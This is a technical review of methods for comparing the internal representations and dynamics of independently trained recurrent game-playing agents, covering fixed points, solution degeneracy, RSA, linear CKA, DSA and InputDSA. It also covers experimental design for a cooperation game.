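Design sometimes affected the similarity between networks more than training did. On a task that required adding up a stream of numbers, trained and untrained networks that used the ReLU activation function were on average more similar to each other than to networks that used tanh. A high similarity score between two trained agents might therefore reflect their common design more than anything they learned about the task.

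The researchers found much less variation when they compared fixed points. A fixed point is a hidden state that the network's update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. If the update is hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), then a fixed point h* for the input x* satisfies h* ≈ F(h*, x*). Nearby states follow the approximate rule

hₜ ≈ h* + J(hₜ₋₁ − h*)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state. The eigenvalues of J give the rates at which the state moves towards the fixed point or away from it.

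In one task, networks had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them steered the hidden state from one corner to another when a new value arrived. Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network into a graph that recorded how likely a state was to travel from one fixed point to another. The graphs were very similar across architectures.

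This universality had limits. The method requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the few with a different number (fewer than 10% on the memory task). On the adding task, all the architectures stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points, but the graphs still clustered by activation function. Gated networks also spread the calculation over more dimensions than simpler networks did.

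Fixed points could show how an agent in the running game remembers its partner. Suppose we hold the input at "both players contributed" and watch where the hidden state settles. An agent that stores contribution history with λ = 0.97 will approach a single fixed point, at H = 1, and after many rounds its distance from that point will shrink each round to 0.97 of its previous value. A tit-for-tat agent also has one fixed point but reaches it in one round. An agent that never forgives has two, one for a partner who has always contributed and one for a partner who has ever withheld. The number of fixed points and the rate of approach don't depend on the order of the units, so we could compare agents without matching their units.

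Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variation. They trained 400 simple recurrent networks on each of three tasks, using four network sizes. Even networks with identical settings developed different solutions. In one task, the network receives two pulses separated by an interval and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks timed both intervals with the same series of hidden states, while others used a separate region of their state space for each.

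Many of these differences appeared only when the researchers tested the networks on inputs outside the training range. For example, some networks responded again if the second pulse arrived late, after their first response. Turner and colleagues summarised each network's long-term behaviour as a small graph and found that four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks on the timing task. Changing the architecture changed how often each type appeared but did not determine which one a network learned. The most common solution among GRUs never appeared among the 400 simple networks, while other solutions appeared in every architecture.

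The two studies agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on a version of the adding task and found that responses to unfamiliar inputs differed only in degree. They conjecture that the tasks in the 2019 study leave less freedom because the network must give an informative output at every moment, whereas their own tasks require one only at the end of a trial. The running game falls between these cases, since an agent must act in every round but will encounter only a tiny fraction of the possible histories in training. Two agents could play alike against every scripted partner yet react differently to one that withholds for fifty rounds and then starts contributing. A test set should include such partners, and perhaps episodes longer than 100 rounds.

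### What makes separate runs more alike

Solution degeneracy is the tendency of networks to solve the same task in different ways. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) investigated its causes in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared groups of 50 that differed only in their random initial weights. They stopped training each network when it reached a set level of error, so that differences in skill would not be mistaken for differences in solution.

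Huang and colleagues measured degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they measured the spread of the networks' errors on trials longer than any in training. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's activity changes over time and measured the distance between these rules, allowing for rotation. For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' recurrent connections after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

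Harder tasks made the dynamics of separate networks more alike but their weights less alike. Stronger feature learning, meaning that training reshapes the network's internal features instead of mostly reusing its random initial ones, had the same two effects. Larger networks and constraints on network structure reduced degeneracy in behaviour, dynamics and weights. Lengthening the delay over which a network had to remember a number made both dynamics and behaviour more consistent across networks.

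These results suggest making the running game harder if the aim is to make convergence as likely as possible. A partner that responds to the agent's conduct over the last ten rounds would require more memory than one that responds only to the last round. But when Huang and colleagues compared representations with SVCCA, the four factors did not have the same effects as they had on dynamics. Agents facing the harder partner might therefore update their memories more similarly without placing the same situations close together.

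*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides more direct evidence about representations. Park trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received only arbitrary labels for the cities and the answers to the questions, never the coordinates, so researchers could probe them for a map that was not in their inputs.

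Networks trained on a single type of question formed quite different representations, and even networks trained on the same type varied substantially between seeds. When each network learned several types, agreement rose and seeds varied less. For networks with no question types in common, the average CKA score in the middle layers levelled off at about 0.85 once each had learned two or three types. Better performance alone does not explain the rise in agreement, because single-task networks had already answered their own questions accurately.

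In the running game, a similar comparison would train some agents on one social dilemma and others on several, with different payoffs or partners. If a partner's generosity matters in all of them, a single summary of it might serve every game, and separate agents might be more likely to learn that summary. Park's study makes this prediction reasonable, but it is tentative because the study used three seeds per condition and did not compare architectures. The study also dealt with the positions of cities, which are fixed, while a partner's record changes.

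Independently trained networks can also agree on one part of a solution and differ on another. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks from different seeds to switch between four rhythms. In every network, the slowest rhythm relied on a distinct population of units, but the units that the three faster rhythms had in common differed from run to run. A study of game-playing agents should likewise report similarity separately for contribution history and partner welfare, since an overall score could hide agreement on one and disagreement on the other.

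### When the training method produces the agreement

If all thirty agents find the same solution, it might be the only good one, or just the one that standard training finds most easily. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) devised a way to tell which.

They first trained forty ordinary networks on the adding task, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All forty learned the familiar solution of storing the total along a line of fixed points, and a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly. This looks like strong convergence if we compare only across seeds.

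Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks on the same task while penalising any similarity to a reference network:

total loss = task error + penalty strength × similarity to the reference

These networks learned a different solution to the task, based on oscillations. In the three-channel memory task, penalised networks held the values without using stable fixed points. Some of the alternative solutions outperformed the standard one under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The task therefore did not require the agreement among the original forty, which reflected the training method's bias toward simple solutions.

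The choice of similarity measure matters here because a network could keep the reference solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest with large, irrelevant activity. This would push CKA and other measures based on overall geometry towards zero without changing how the network solves the task. Qian and Pehlevan instead penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the reference network's activity, which adding irrelevant activity cannot hide.

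The same method could strengthen a test of natural abstraction. An experimenter could train an agent to earn as much as a reference agent while representing the game as differently as possible, then look for contribution history (H) in its representation. However, the penalty for similarity has to exempt the directions that drive the network's output, because otherwise it would penalize correct answers. If an agent's probability of contributing simply rises with H, then H can be recovered from its output regardless of what the rest of the network represents. The test would be more informative for a variable that affects choices only in combination with others.

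In the later study *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (2026), Qian and Pehlevan show how particular training choices affect which solution a network learns. They analyse a linear network that receives a number and must report it after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in a single, slowly fading direction, and ordinary training finds a similar solution. Keeping the total activity small instead favours passing the number along a chain of directions and amplifying it just in time for the report. Networks that do this are very sensitive to noise, so requiring the network to withstand noise favours other solutions.

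For the thirty agents in the running game, the experimental conditions should therefore include penalties on weights or activity and any noise added during training. If every agent has the same penalty on large weights, that penalty may cause them all to store a betrayal in the same persistent form. Repeating some of the runs with a penalty on activity would test this with little extra compute.

### Grouping agents by behaviour

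Agents in a social dilemma can differ in their behavior as well as in the computation that produces it. Some of the pairs trained by Weis and colleagues collapsed into mutual withholding while others continued to cooperate, depending on the seed. An agent that always withholds has little use for its partner's history, so we would expect its hidden states to differ from those of a conditional cooperator. This difference would result from the two policies and would not show that agents with the same policy encode their partners differently.

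An agent's policy can also shape its representation, which in turn shapes the policy. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a single agent that chooses between two branches, S and E. After choosing, the agent observes two of three numbers and has to reproduce them. Its reward is a fixed amount for the branch minus the squared errors, and the fixed amount is larger on E.

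The difficulty arises because an agent that can represent only two dimensions has to let some of the three numbers overlap, and overlapping numbers interfere with each other when they occur together. Numbers 1 and 2 never occur together on S, so an agent that usually chooses S can let them overlap without interference. When it tries E, where they do occur together, it performs badly and rates S as better. With more practice on E, it could have rearranged its representation and earned more.

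Shi and colleagues trained neural networks on this task with PPO, starting some with a preference for S and others with a preference for E. With two dimensions available, all 100 agents that initially preferred E ended up choosing it more than half the time, but only 4 of the 100 that initially preferred S did. The two groups developed interference between different pairs of numbers, and the average return was 0.131 higher in the group that initially preferred E. With 64 dimensions, interference was small and every agent came to favour E, regardless of its initial preference.

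The experiment involved no partner and measured interference, so we cannot infer from it how far a similarity score between the groups would fall. It does show that agents with the same architecture, task and learning algorithm can end up with different policies and different representations that support each other. Something similar could happen in the running game. An agent that starts by withholding will see few long stretches of mutual contribution, so it may never learn to tell a partner who reliably reciprocates from one who contributes at random. Its poor predictions would then make cooperation look unrewarding. Larger networks might reduce the problem.

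The experimenter can have all the agents play the same set of test partners with learning switched off, record how often each agent contributes after each kind of history, and group agents whose contribution rates are similar. Average reward is a poor substitute because two agents could earn the same amount, one by exploiting generous partners and the other by cooperating with reciprocal ones.

Suppose a researcher skips this step and has ten agents in each of three architectures. All the agents in two architectures cooperate, and all those in the third withhold. Similarity depends only on behaviour, and equals 0.8 for two agents that behave alike and 0.4 for two that do not. The average similarity within architectures is then 0.8. Of the 300 pairs that cross architectures, 100 join two cooperators and 200 join a cooperator to a withholder, so their average is about 0.53. If the researcher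 looked only at these averages, they would report a large effect of architecture when there is none.

Comparing the 100 cross-architecture pairs of cooperators would correct the mistake, but it would not show how withholders in the other two architectures represent their partners, because neither produced any. The experimenter would need more seeds, or different starting policies, to obtain both kinds of behaviour in each architecture. Results for the whole population are still worth reporting alongside those for each group, because we might expect a natural abstraction to appear in agents that behave differently, provided they all have a use for it.

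### How many agents are enough

Training three architectures with ten seeds each gives 30 agents, which form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Each architecture has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs within it, or 135 in total. The other 300 pairs combine agents from different architectures, with 10 × 10 = 100 pairs for each of the three combinations.

The 435 similarity scores are not 435 independent pieces of evidence. Every agent appears in 29 pairs, so a single unusual agent lowers 29 scores at once. A simple model makes the consequence visible. Let the similarity between agents i and j be

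sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average, aᵢ and aⱼ are the agents' individual tendencies to resemble others, and eᵢⱼ is particular to the pair. If the a terms have variance σₐ², the e terms have variance σₑ² and there are n agents, the variance of the average over all pairs is

4σₐ²/n + 2σₑ²/(n(n − 1)).

If both standard deviations are 0.05, the standard error of the average is about 0.018 with 30 agents and about 0.065 with three. Treating the pairs as independent would give about 0.004 for 30 agents, which is more than four times too small and could make a chance difference look convincing. The first term dominates and shrinks only with the number of agents, so recording more rounds from the same 30 would barely reduce the standard error.

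A bootstrap that resamples agents accounts for this dependence. The researcher draws ten agents at random from each architecture, with replacement, recomputes the average similarity from the pairs among them, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty. An agent will often be drawn twice, and the researcher should leave out pairs that match an agent with itself, because their similarity is exactly 1. A typical draw would include about 13 or 14 such pairs among the 135 within-architecture pairs, enough to raise the average noticeably. If agents have trained together, the researcher should draw whole training runs instead of individual agents.

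Resampling agents measures uncertainty about seeds but not about architectures, which stay fixed. Three architectures are too few to represent all possible designs, and two of the three suggested here are gated recurrent networks. Reporting the GRU–LSTM, GRU–transformer and LSTM–transformer averages separately is therefore better than combining all 300 pairs. If only the GRUs and LSTMs agree, their similar gates are an obvious possible explanation.

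## Comparing representational geometry on shared histories

Each of these averages combines many scores, each comparing two agents' matrices of hidden states. All the agents must receive the same recorded rounds so that a given row represents the same situation in both matrices. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) state this assumption in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

### Building the shared histories

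Letting each agent generate its own test data would not work. Huang and Rajan (*InputDSA*, 2026) point out that chance differences in the actions of reinforcement learning agents change the inputs they receive, which can make their behaviour diverge drastically later in training. In the running game, a cooperator and an exploiter facing the same partner would soon observe different outcomes, so their hidden states would differ even if both agents encoded the partner in the same way.

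In a replay, the researcher switches learning off and gives the agent the recorded outcome of each round in turn. The agent updates its hidden state as usual, but the recorded move replaces the one it would have made. An agent that always withholds will therefore receive records that show it contributing, and because it saw few such records in training, its hidden states there may be arbitrary. The researcher can check for this by computing how probable the recorded moves are under each agent's policy, then repeating the comparison on only the histories that all the agents could plausibly have produced.

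The histories also need to be balanced, so that contribution history (H) and partner welfare (W) are uncorrelated with each other and with simpler variables. Let c be the discounted sum of the partner's contributions and g the same sum for the agent's contributions, with λ = δ. Then W = 2g − c, and in any round H is proportional to c. If the recorded moves are independent coin tosses, g and c have equal variance and no correlation, so the correlation between H and W is −1/√5, or about −0.45. The correlation between H and W is zero if the two players make the same move in three rounds out of four, because their moves then have a correlation of 0.5, which cancels the negative contribution from −c.

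The researcher can balance the remaining variables by sorting a large pool of histories into cells. Suppose the researcher stops each history after round 20, 40, 60 or 80, and classifies it by the outcome of the last round (four possibilities) and by whether H and W are each high or low. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 cells, and keeping ten histories per cell gives 640 histories. Each of the four outcomes gives the agent a different reward (1, −1, 2 or 0), so balancing the last outcome balances both the partner's last action and the agent's latest reward.

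The agent's accumulated reward is harder to control for. With the same discounting it equals 2c − g, which is 1.5c − 0.5W. Fixing the round number, H and W therefore fixes the accumulated reward too, whichever histories we select. Separating the partner's generosity from the agent's own success over many rounds requires a different game. SODE's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 would work, because the joint term in those rewards lets the agent's total vary while H and W stay fixed.

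The last step before the comparison is averaging. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, an analysis of brain recordings, sorted trials into 16 bins by stimulus orientation and split each bin into odd and even trials. The researchers averaged the responses within each half and computed distances between the averages. The split gave them two independent sets of distances, so they could check that the pattern was reliable.

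In the running game, averaging the ten histories in each cell leaves 64 rows per agent. Averaging brain recordings reduces noise, but these agents produce the same hidden state every time they receive the same history, so averaging their states removes the effects of details such as the exact order of early moves. An analyst who averages is choosing to treat those details as irrelevant, so it's worth repeating the comparison on all 640 histories.

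### RSA and linear CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has two steps. For each agent, the researcher computes the distance between the hidden states for every pair of situations:

d(i, j) = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The researcher then correlates one agent's distances with the other's, counting each pair of situations once, so 64 situations give 2,016 distances per agent. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a common version with Euclidean (straight-line) distances and Spearman's rank correlation. Researchers can use other measures for either step, and *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, treats RSA as a family of methods that differ in how they compare situations and how they compare the resulting tables.

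Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two agents' matrices after subtracting each column's average. For the linear version,

CKA = ‖R₂ᵀR₁‖² / (‖R₁ᵀR₁‖ ‖R₂ᵀR₂‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator measures how strongly each unit of one agent varies with each unit of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same numerator results from taking each agent's table of dot products between situations, multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. CKA is therefore also a comparison of how two agents relate situations to one another.

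RSA with Euclidean distances gives the same score if the hidden states are rotated, which includes reordering the units, or if every activation is multiplied by the same number. The same is true of linear CKA. The three agents in the first section, which stored H and W in different orders or as a sum and a difference, would therefore all score 1 with one another on both measures. In some other versions of RSA, a rotation can change the distance between two situations, for example when that distance depends on the correlation of activity across units.

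Neither measure is invariant to general linear maps, such as stretching the hidden states in one direction. Consider four situations that differ only in the partner's last two moves: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the older move first. One agent stores the older move in unit 1 and the latest in unit 2. A second agent does the same, but its unit 1 is three times as active. A linear probe would do equally well on both after adjusting its weights, but the similarity between the two agents is 0.78 under linear CKA and 0.56 under RSA with Pearson correlation.

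Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map is uninformative when a network has at least as many units as there are situations, because it gives the same score to any representations that keep all the situations linearly independent. Such a measure would therefore be uninformative for a GRU with 128 units and 64 averaged situations.

They also argue that scale is informative, since networks trained from different initial weights tend to have the most variance along similar directions. In one test, they trained ten image classifiers with ten layers each and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another network. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation. Linear CKA did not have this advantage on transformers,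 where all the measures did reasonably well and one based on canonical correlation was among the best.

Matching layers is also easier than deciding whether two agents have the same social variable, and the scale of a direction can be misleading in that decision. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the earlier point about rescaled and duplicated units to linear CKA, so a low CKA score does not show that two agents hold different information.

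### The four-history example

The same four situations show how far the measures can disagree. Suppose two new agents, A and B, have one unit each. Agent A's unit stores the number of times the partner contributed in the last two rounds, and agent B's stores only the partner's latest move.

| Partner's last two moves | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 1 |
| CD | 1 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | 1 |
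| DD | 0 | 0 |

A probe for the number of contributions reaches a correlation of 1 in agent A but at most 0.71 in agent B, because the latest move reveals only part of the count. RSA requires the distances for all six pairs of situations.

| Pair of situations | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| CC and CD | 1 | 1 |
| CC and DC | 1 | 0 |
| CC and DD | 2 | 1 |
| CD and DC | 0 | 1 |
| CD and DD | 1 | 0 |
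| DC and DD | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 0. In A, every pair is at the average distance of 1 except CC and DD, which are further apart, and CD and DC, which are closer together. B has the same distance for these two pairs. B's distances vary among the other four pairs, but A's are all equal there. The rank correlation is also 0.

Linear CKA is 0.5. With one unit per agent, it reduces to the squared correlation between the two units, which is 0.71². CKA and the probe therefore give the same result here, apart from the squaring, because the probe predicts agent A's unit.

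CKA detects a similarity that RSA does not because CKA uses each situation's position relative to the average. Both agents place CC above average and DD below it. Half of the CKA numerator comes from the dot product of each situation with itself, which has no counterpart in a table of distances between different situations. Squaring the distances before correlating them would raise RSA to about 0.19. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that a centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA. In this example, if we subtract the row and column averages from each table of squared distances, including the zeros on the diagonal, the cosine between the two centred tables is 0.5, the same as linear CKA.

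A low RSA score can occur even when a variable is perfectly decodable from both agents. In the agent that stores the partner's two moves in separate units, a probe can recover the full count by adding the units. This agent's linear CKA with agent A is 0.71, but its RSA with agent A is 0. It places CD and DC as far apart as CC and DD, whereas agent A does not distinguish CD from DC. The two agents would therefore appear to agree completely about the partner's generosity if researchers reported only probes, and not at all if they reported only RSA.

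RSA and CKA usually disagree less when they are computed over more situations. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares brain activity between people as they view scenes. CKA and RSA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA scores were higher in one region and lower in early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. Switching RSA from an ordinary correlation to a rank correlation made almost no difference.

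Trained networks can also differ in geometry even when the same information can be linearly decoded from them. Park could linearly decode city positions from most of the networks trained on a single type of question, although the cities' representations ranged in shape from thin threads to separate clusters.

### Why a high overall score says little about partners

A similarity score for whole hidden states mixes the variables we are interested in with everything else the agents represent. High-variance features count more than low-variance ones, especially in CKA. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each network, with each pair weighted in proportion to the product of its two variances. If both directions in one pair have nine times the variance of those in another, the first pair gets 81 times the weight.

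For example, the similarities between two of their image classifiers lay mostly in the directions with the largest variance. The last layer before the output had about ten such directions, the same as the number of categories in the data. A game-playing agent might similarly have a few large directions for the outcome of the last round or the number of rounds played. Two agents could share these directions and still represent a partner completely differently.

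Two invented pairs of agents illustrate this. Each agent has a large unit and a small unit, and the large unit has three times the spread of the small one. In the first pair, both agents encode round number in the large unit, but one encodes H in the small unit and the other encodes W. In the second pair, both agents encode H in the small unit, but one encodes round number in the large unit and the other encodes its own latest reward. Each variable takes two equally common values, and the variables are independent of one another across a large set of histories.

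| Measure | Pair 1: only round number in common | Pair 2: only H in common |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| RSA | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Partial RSA | 0 | 0.66 |
| Linear CKA after removing nuisance variables | 0 | 1 |

The scores in the first two rows are the reverse of what a study of social representations needs. The agents that represent their partners differently score almost perfectly, and the agents with an identical code for contribution history appear unrelated. Balancing the histories makes H independent of round number across the test set, but it doesn't fix the scores, because round number still varies and dominates the distances. Shuffling the pairing of rows between agents, a standard way to find the score expected by chance, doesn't help either, because the agents in the first pair do represent something in the same way.

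### Isolating the social variables

One remedy is to build a model distance table, which contains the distances an agent would have if it represented only one variable. For contribution history, the entry for situations i and j is |Hᵢ − Hⱼ|. The researcher makes similar tables for W, round number, the agent's latest reward and the partner's last action, then correlates each with the agent's own distance table. Fitting all the model tables in one regression shows how much each adds to the others.

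In the four-history example, the model table for the number of contributions is identical to agent A's table, and the one for the latest move is identical to agent B's. The agent that stores both moves separately has a correlation of 0 with the contributions table and 0.5 with the latest-move table. A poor match therefore doesn't mean that an agent lacks the variable, so researchers should also report a probe's score.

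Two agents can also both correlate with the model for H without correlating with each other. If each agent's distance table has a correlation of 0.5 with that model, the correlation between the two tables could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so we still have to compare the agents directly.

Partial RSA makes this comparison while controlling for a nuisance variable, which is one that the study is not about. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the agents' distance tables, and r₁ₘ and r₂ₘ their correlations with the model table for round number. The partial correlation is

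(r₁₂ − r₁ₘr₂ₘ) / √((1 − r₁ₘ²)(1 − r₂ₘ²))

In the first invented pair, r₁₂ is about 0.93 and each agent's correlation with the round-number table is about 0.96. The product of those two correlations is also about 0.93, so the numerator is zero and the apparent agreement disappears. Regression extends the method to several nuisance variables.

Partial RSA gives only 0.66 in the second pair, although the two codes for H are identical. Euclidean distance combines features under a square root, so a difference in H adds 1 to the distance between two situations if the large unit is equal in both, but only about 0.16 if it differs. Subtracting a model table cannot remove this dependence on the large unit. Partial RSA would give 1 with squared distances, because each feature then contributes separately.

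A more direct method is to remove the nuisance variables from the hidden states before comparing them. The researcher fits a regression that predicts each unit's activity from the nuisance variables and keeps only what it fails to predict:

R′ = R − Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀR

Here R is the centred matrix of hidden states, and the columns of Z are the nuisance variables, also centred. Each round number except a reference round has its own column, which avoids assuming that activity rises or falls steadily through an episode. Removing the nuisance variables leaves only the small unit in both invented pairs, and linear CKA then gives the correct values, 0 and 1.

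This method works best on balanced histories. If partners in the test set tended to be generous in later rounds, removing round number would also remove part of H. The regression also removes only the additive effects of round number. If an agent encoded H more strongly as the episode went on, its representations would still carry a trace of round number after the regression.

The researcher can avoid this last problem by comparing only situations with the same round number and last outcome. The 64-cell design has 16 such groups of four situations, which leaves 96 of the 2,016 pairs. The nuisance variables cannot contribute to these distances by themselves, but the result will be less precise with so few pairs.

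*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects the similarity tables instead of the hidden states. It adjusts RSA and CKA for similarities between the inputs, which can make two networks look alike because similar inputs tend to produce similar activity in both. The corrected measures still ignore rotation and uniform scaling. In the running game, a table of similarities between the last outcomes would be a natural choice for the correction.

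Before they see the scores, researchers have to decide which variables to treat as nuisances. The agent's own latest reward is an obvious candidate, but an agent might represent its partner's generosity largely through the rewards it receives, in which case removing reward would also remove part of that representation. A study could report the comparison with and without reward removed, and describe any agreement that disappears as agreement about reward.

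### Comparing how memories change

RSA and CKA treat the hidden states as a collection of points and ignore their order. A recurrent agent's computation, however, lies in how one state leads to the next. Suppose two agents each keep a discounted average of their partner's contributions in a unit that starts at 0, one with λ = 0.97 and the other with λ = 0.5. After 100 rounds with a partner who always contributes, the unit would reach 0.95 in the first agent and 1.00 in the second. With a partner who never contributes, it would stay at 0 in both. On a test set of these steady partners, the two agents would have nearly the same geometry, even though a missed contribution would affect the first agent's state for dozens of rounds and the second's for only a few.

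Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares the rules by which states change, and Huang and colleagues used it in their study of recurrent networks to measure differences in dynamics. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Beyond Geometry*. The method first joins each hidden state with several earlier ones to form a longer vector, because a nonlinear system often looks more nearly linear when described this way. It then fits a matrix F that predicts the next vector from the current one. Finally, it looks for the rotation Q that makes two networks' matrices as similar as possible:

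distance = min over Q of ‖F₁ − QF₂Q⁻¹‖

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks with four architectures. They trained all of them on the three-channel memory task for which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found similar arrangements of fixed points. Every network received the same 64 input sequences. Procrustes analysis, a geometric method that rotates one set of states onto another and measures the remaining difference, separated the networks by architecture. The DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier using them identified the architecture only slightly better than chance.

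The reverse case used three kinds of noisy network, which make decisions using two stable states, a line of stable states, or a single stable state. Their inputs had been adjusted to make the average paths of their hidden states indistinguishable. A classifier based on DSA distances identified the kind of network almost perfectly, while Procrustes analysis did not easily separate them.

*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that the number of earlier states used in DSA has to be tuned to the system, or the linear rule will miss nonlinear behaviour. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 earlier states for the memory task and 10 for another network, whereas *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) used 33, spaced six steps apart. An episode of the running game has only 100 rounds, so a window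 of 75 would leave very little data to fit from each episode.

### Separating memory from input

A more serious problem for game-playing agents is that plain DSA assumes a system that runs by itself. The hidden state in the running game changes largely because the partner has just done something. Huang and Rajan describe a version called InputDSA, which they developed with Ostrow and others, that fits two matrices:

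hₜ ≈ Fhₜ₋₁ + Goₜ

F describes how the state changes by itself, and G describes the immediate effect of the observation oₜ. InputDSA compares agents through the sequence G, FG, F²G and so on, which gives the effect of an observation after zero, one, two or more steps. For an agent that keeps the running sum c with λ = 0.97, the effect of a contribution is 1, then 0.97, then 0.94. With λ = 0.5, it is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. InputDSA would therefore detect the difference that was not visible with steady partners, if the replayed histories include partners who change their behaviour. After aligning the two agents' sequences by rotation, it also gives separate distances for F and G.

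Huang and Rajan applied it to 15 separately trained reinforcement learning agents that have to follow an odour through a windy arena to its source. They compared the five most successful agents with five that failed. The two groups differed clearly in how observations affected their hidden states but not significantly in their internal dynamics. By the end of training, the successful agents responded to observations in similar ways, while the failed agents differed from one another. Averaging over all 15 would have hidden this pattern, which is another reason to group agents by behaviour before comparing them.

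Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, report the same pattern in simulated robots that learn to move. They gave 100 agents different recurrent networks and used the current observation, previous action and previous reward as the input to the analysis. On one of the tasks, the ten best agents had similar dynamics, while the ten worst differed from one another. However, the recurrent weights were fixed in advance, and training adjusted only the policy that read from the network. The similarity may therefore reflect which networks suited the task rather than any convergence learned in the memory itself. Mai and Clarke also trained each agent only once, so they could not separate the effect of the network from that of the seed. The version of the fitting method that Huang and Rajan recommend produced distances above a million on these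 networks, so Mai and Clarke had to use a simpler one.

A DSA distance doesn't show whether two agents compute the same thing. Under the strict definition in *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026), two systems are equivalent if some one-to-one relabelling of states turns every step of one into the corresponding step of the other. Such a relabelling doesn't always appear as a rotation of the fitted matrices, so the DSA distance between equivalent systems can be large. A rotation can also match the matrices of two systems that no such relabelling connects.

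Godara and colleagues propose an alternative that considers only alignments that come from relabelling states. In their tests, it recognised equivalent systems that DSA did not, but they had supplied a family of relabellings that included the correct one. Researchers comparing two trained agents with 128 units each would not know that family.

RSA or CKA on the balanced histories can test whether agents place generous and selfish partners in the same arrangement. Comparing dynamics is more relevant to whether agents gather and forget evidence about a partner in the same way, and it is a useful check when geometry separates agents by architecture. Among the thirty agents, the comparison of dynamics applies most naturally to the ten GRUs and ten LSTMs, with the LSTM's memory cell included in its state, because the transformers have no recurrent state to follow from round to round.

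The 20 recurrent agents form 190 pairs. Ostrow and colleagues needed between 30 seconds and a few minutes per comparison on a graphics processor, so comparing all 190 would take roughly between an hour and a half and most of a day. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) describes a faster version for larger populations.

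## Setting the chance level and the standard of agreement

A similarity score is hard to interpret until we know what unrelated agents would score. In the four-history example, one agent counted the partner's contributions over the last two rounds, another stored only the latest move, and their linear CKA was 0.5. We can estimate the chance level by shuffling the second agent's four rows so that they no longer correspond to the first agent's. Of the 24 possible orders, 16 give 0.5 and the other eight give 0, so the average is 1/3. With only four situations, a score of 0.5 is therefore no evidence that the agents have anything in common.

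### How network size inflates similarity

Gröger and colleagues show that the score expected by chance depends on the size of the networks, including their width, the number of units in a layer. If two agents had 128 units each and their hidden states were independent noise, their linear CKA would average about 0.67 over 64 situations and 0.17 over 640. Each unit of one agent would vary slightly with each unit of the other by chance, and CKA adds up the squares of these relationships, so they cannot cancel out.

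The hidden states of trained agents usually vary along fewer directions than noise does. The participation ratio measures how many directions they effectively use:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, but only 1.22 if there are two directions with variances of 9 and 1. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found average ratios between 1.4 and 22.6 in game-playing networks with 256 units.

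In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues give the average linear CKA over all possible shuffles of n situations:

expected CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

The formula follows from the version of CKA that compares tables of dot products. If we average the second agent's table over every shuffle, each situation occupies every position equally often, so the diagonal entries are all equal and so are the off-diagonal entries. Each row of a centred table sums to zero, so the diagonal total, which shuffling doesn't change, is enough to determine the whole average table. Multiplying this table by the first agent's table entry by entry and summing gives the product of the two diagonal totals divided by n − 1. Dividing by the usual CKA denominator then expresses the result in terms of participation ratios.

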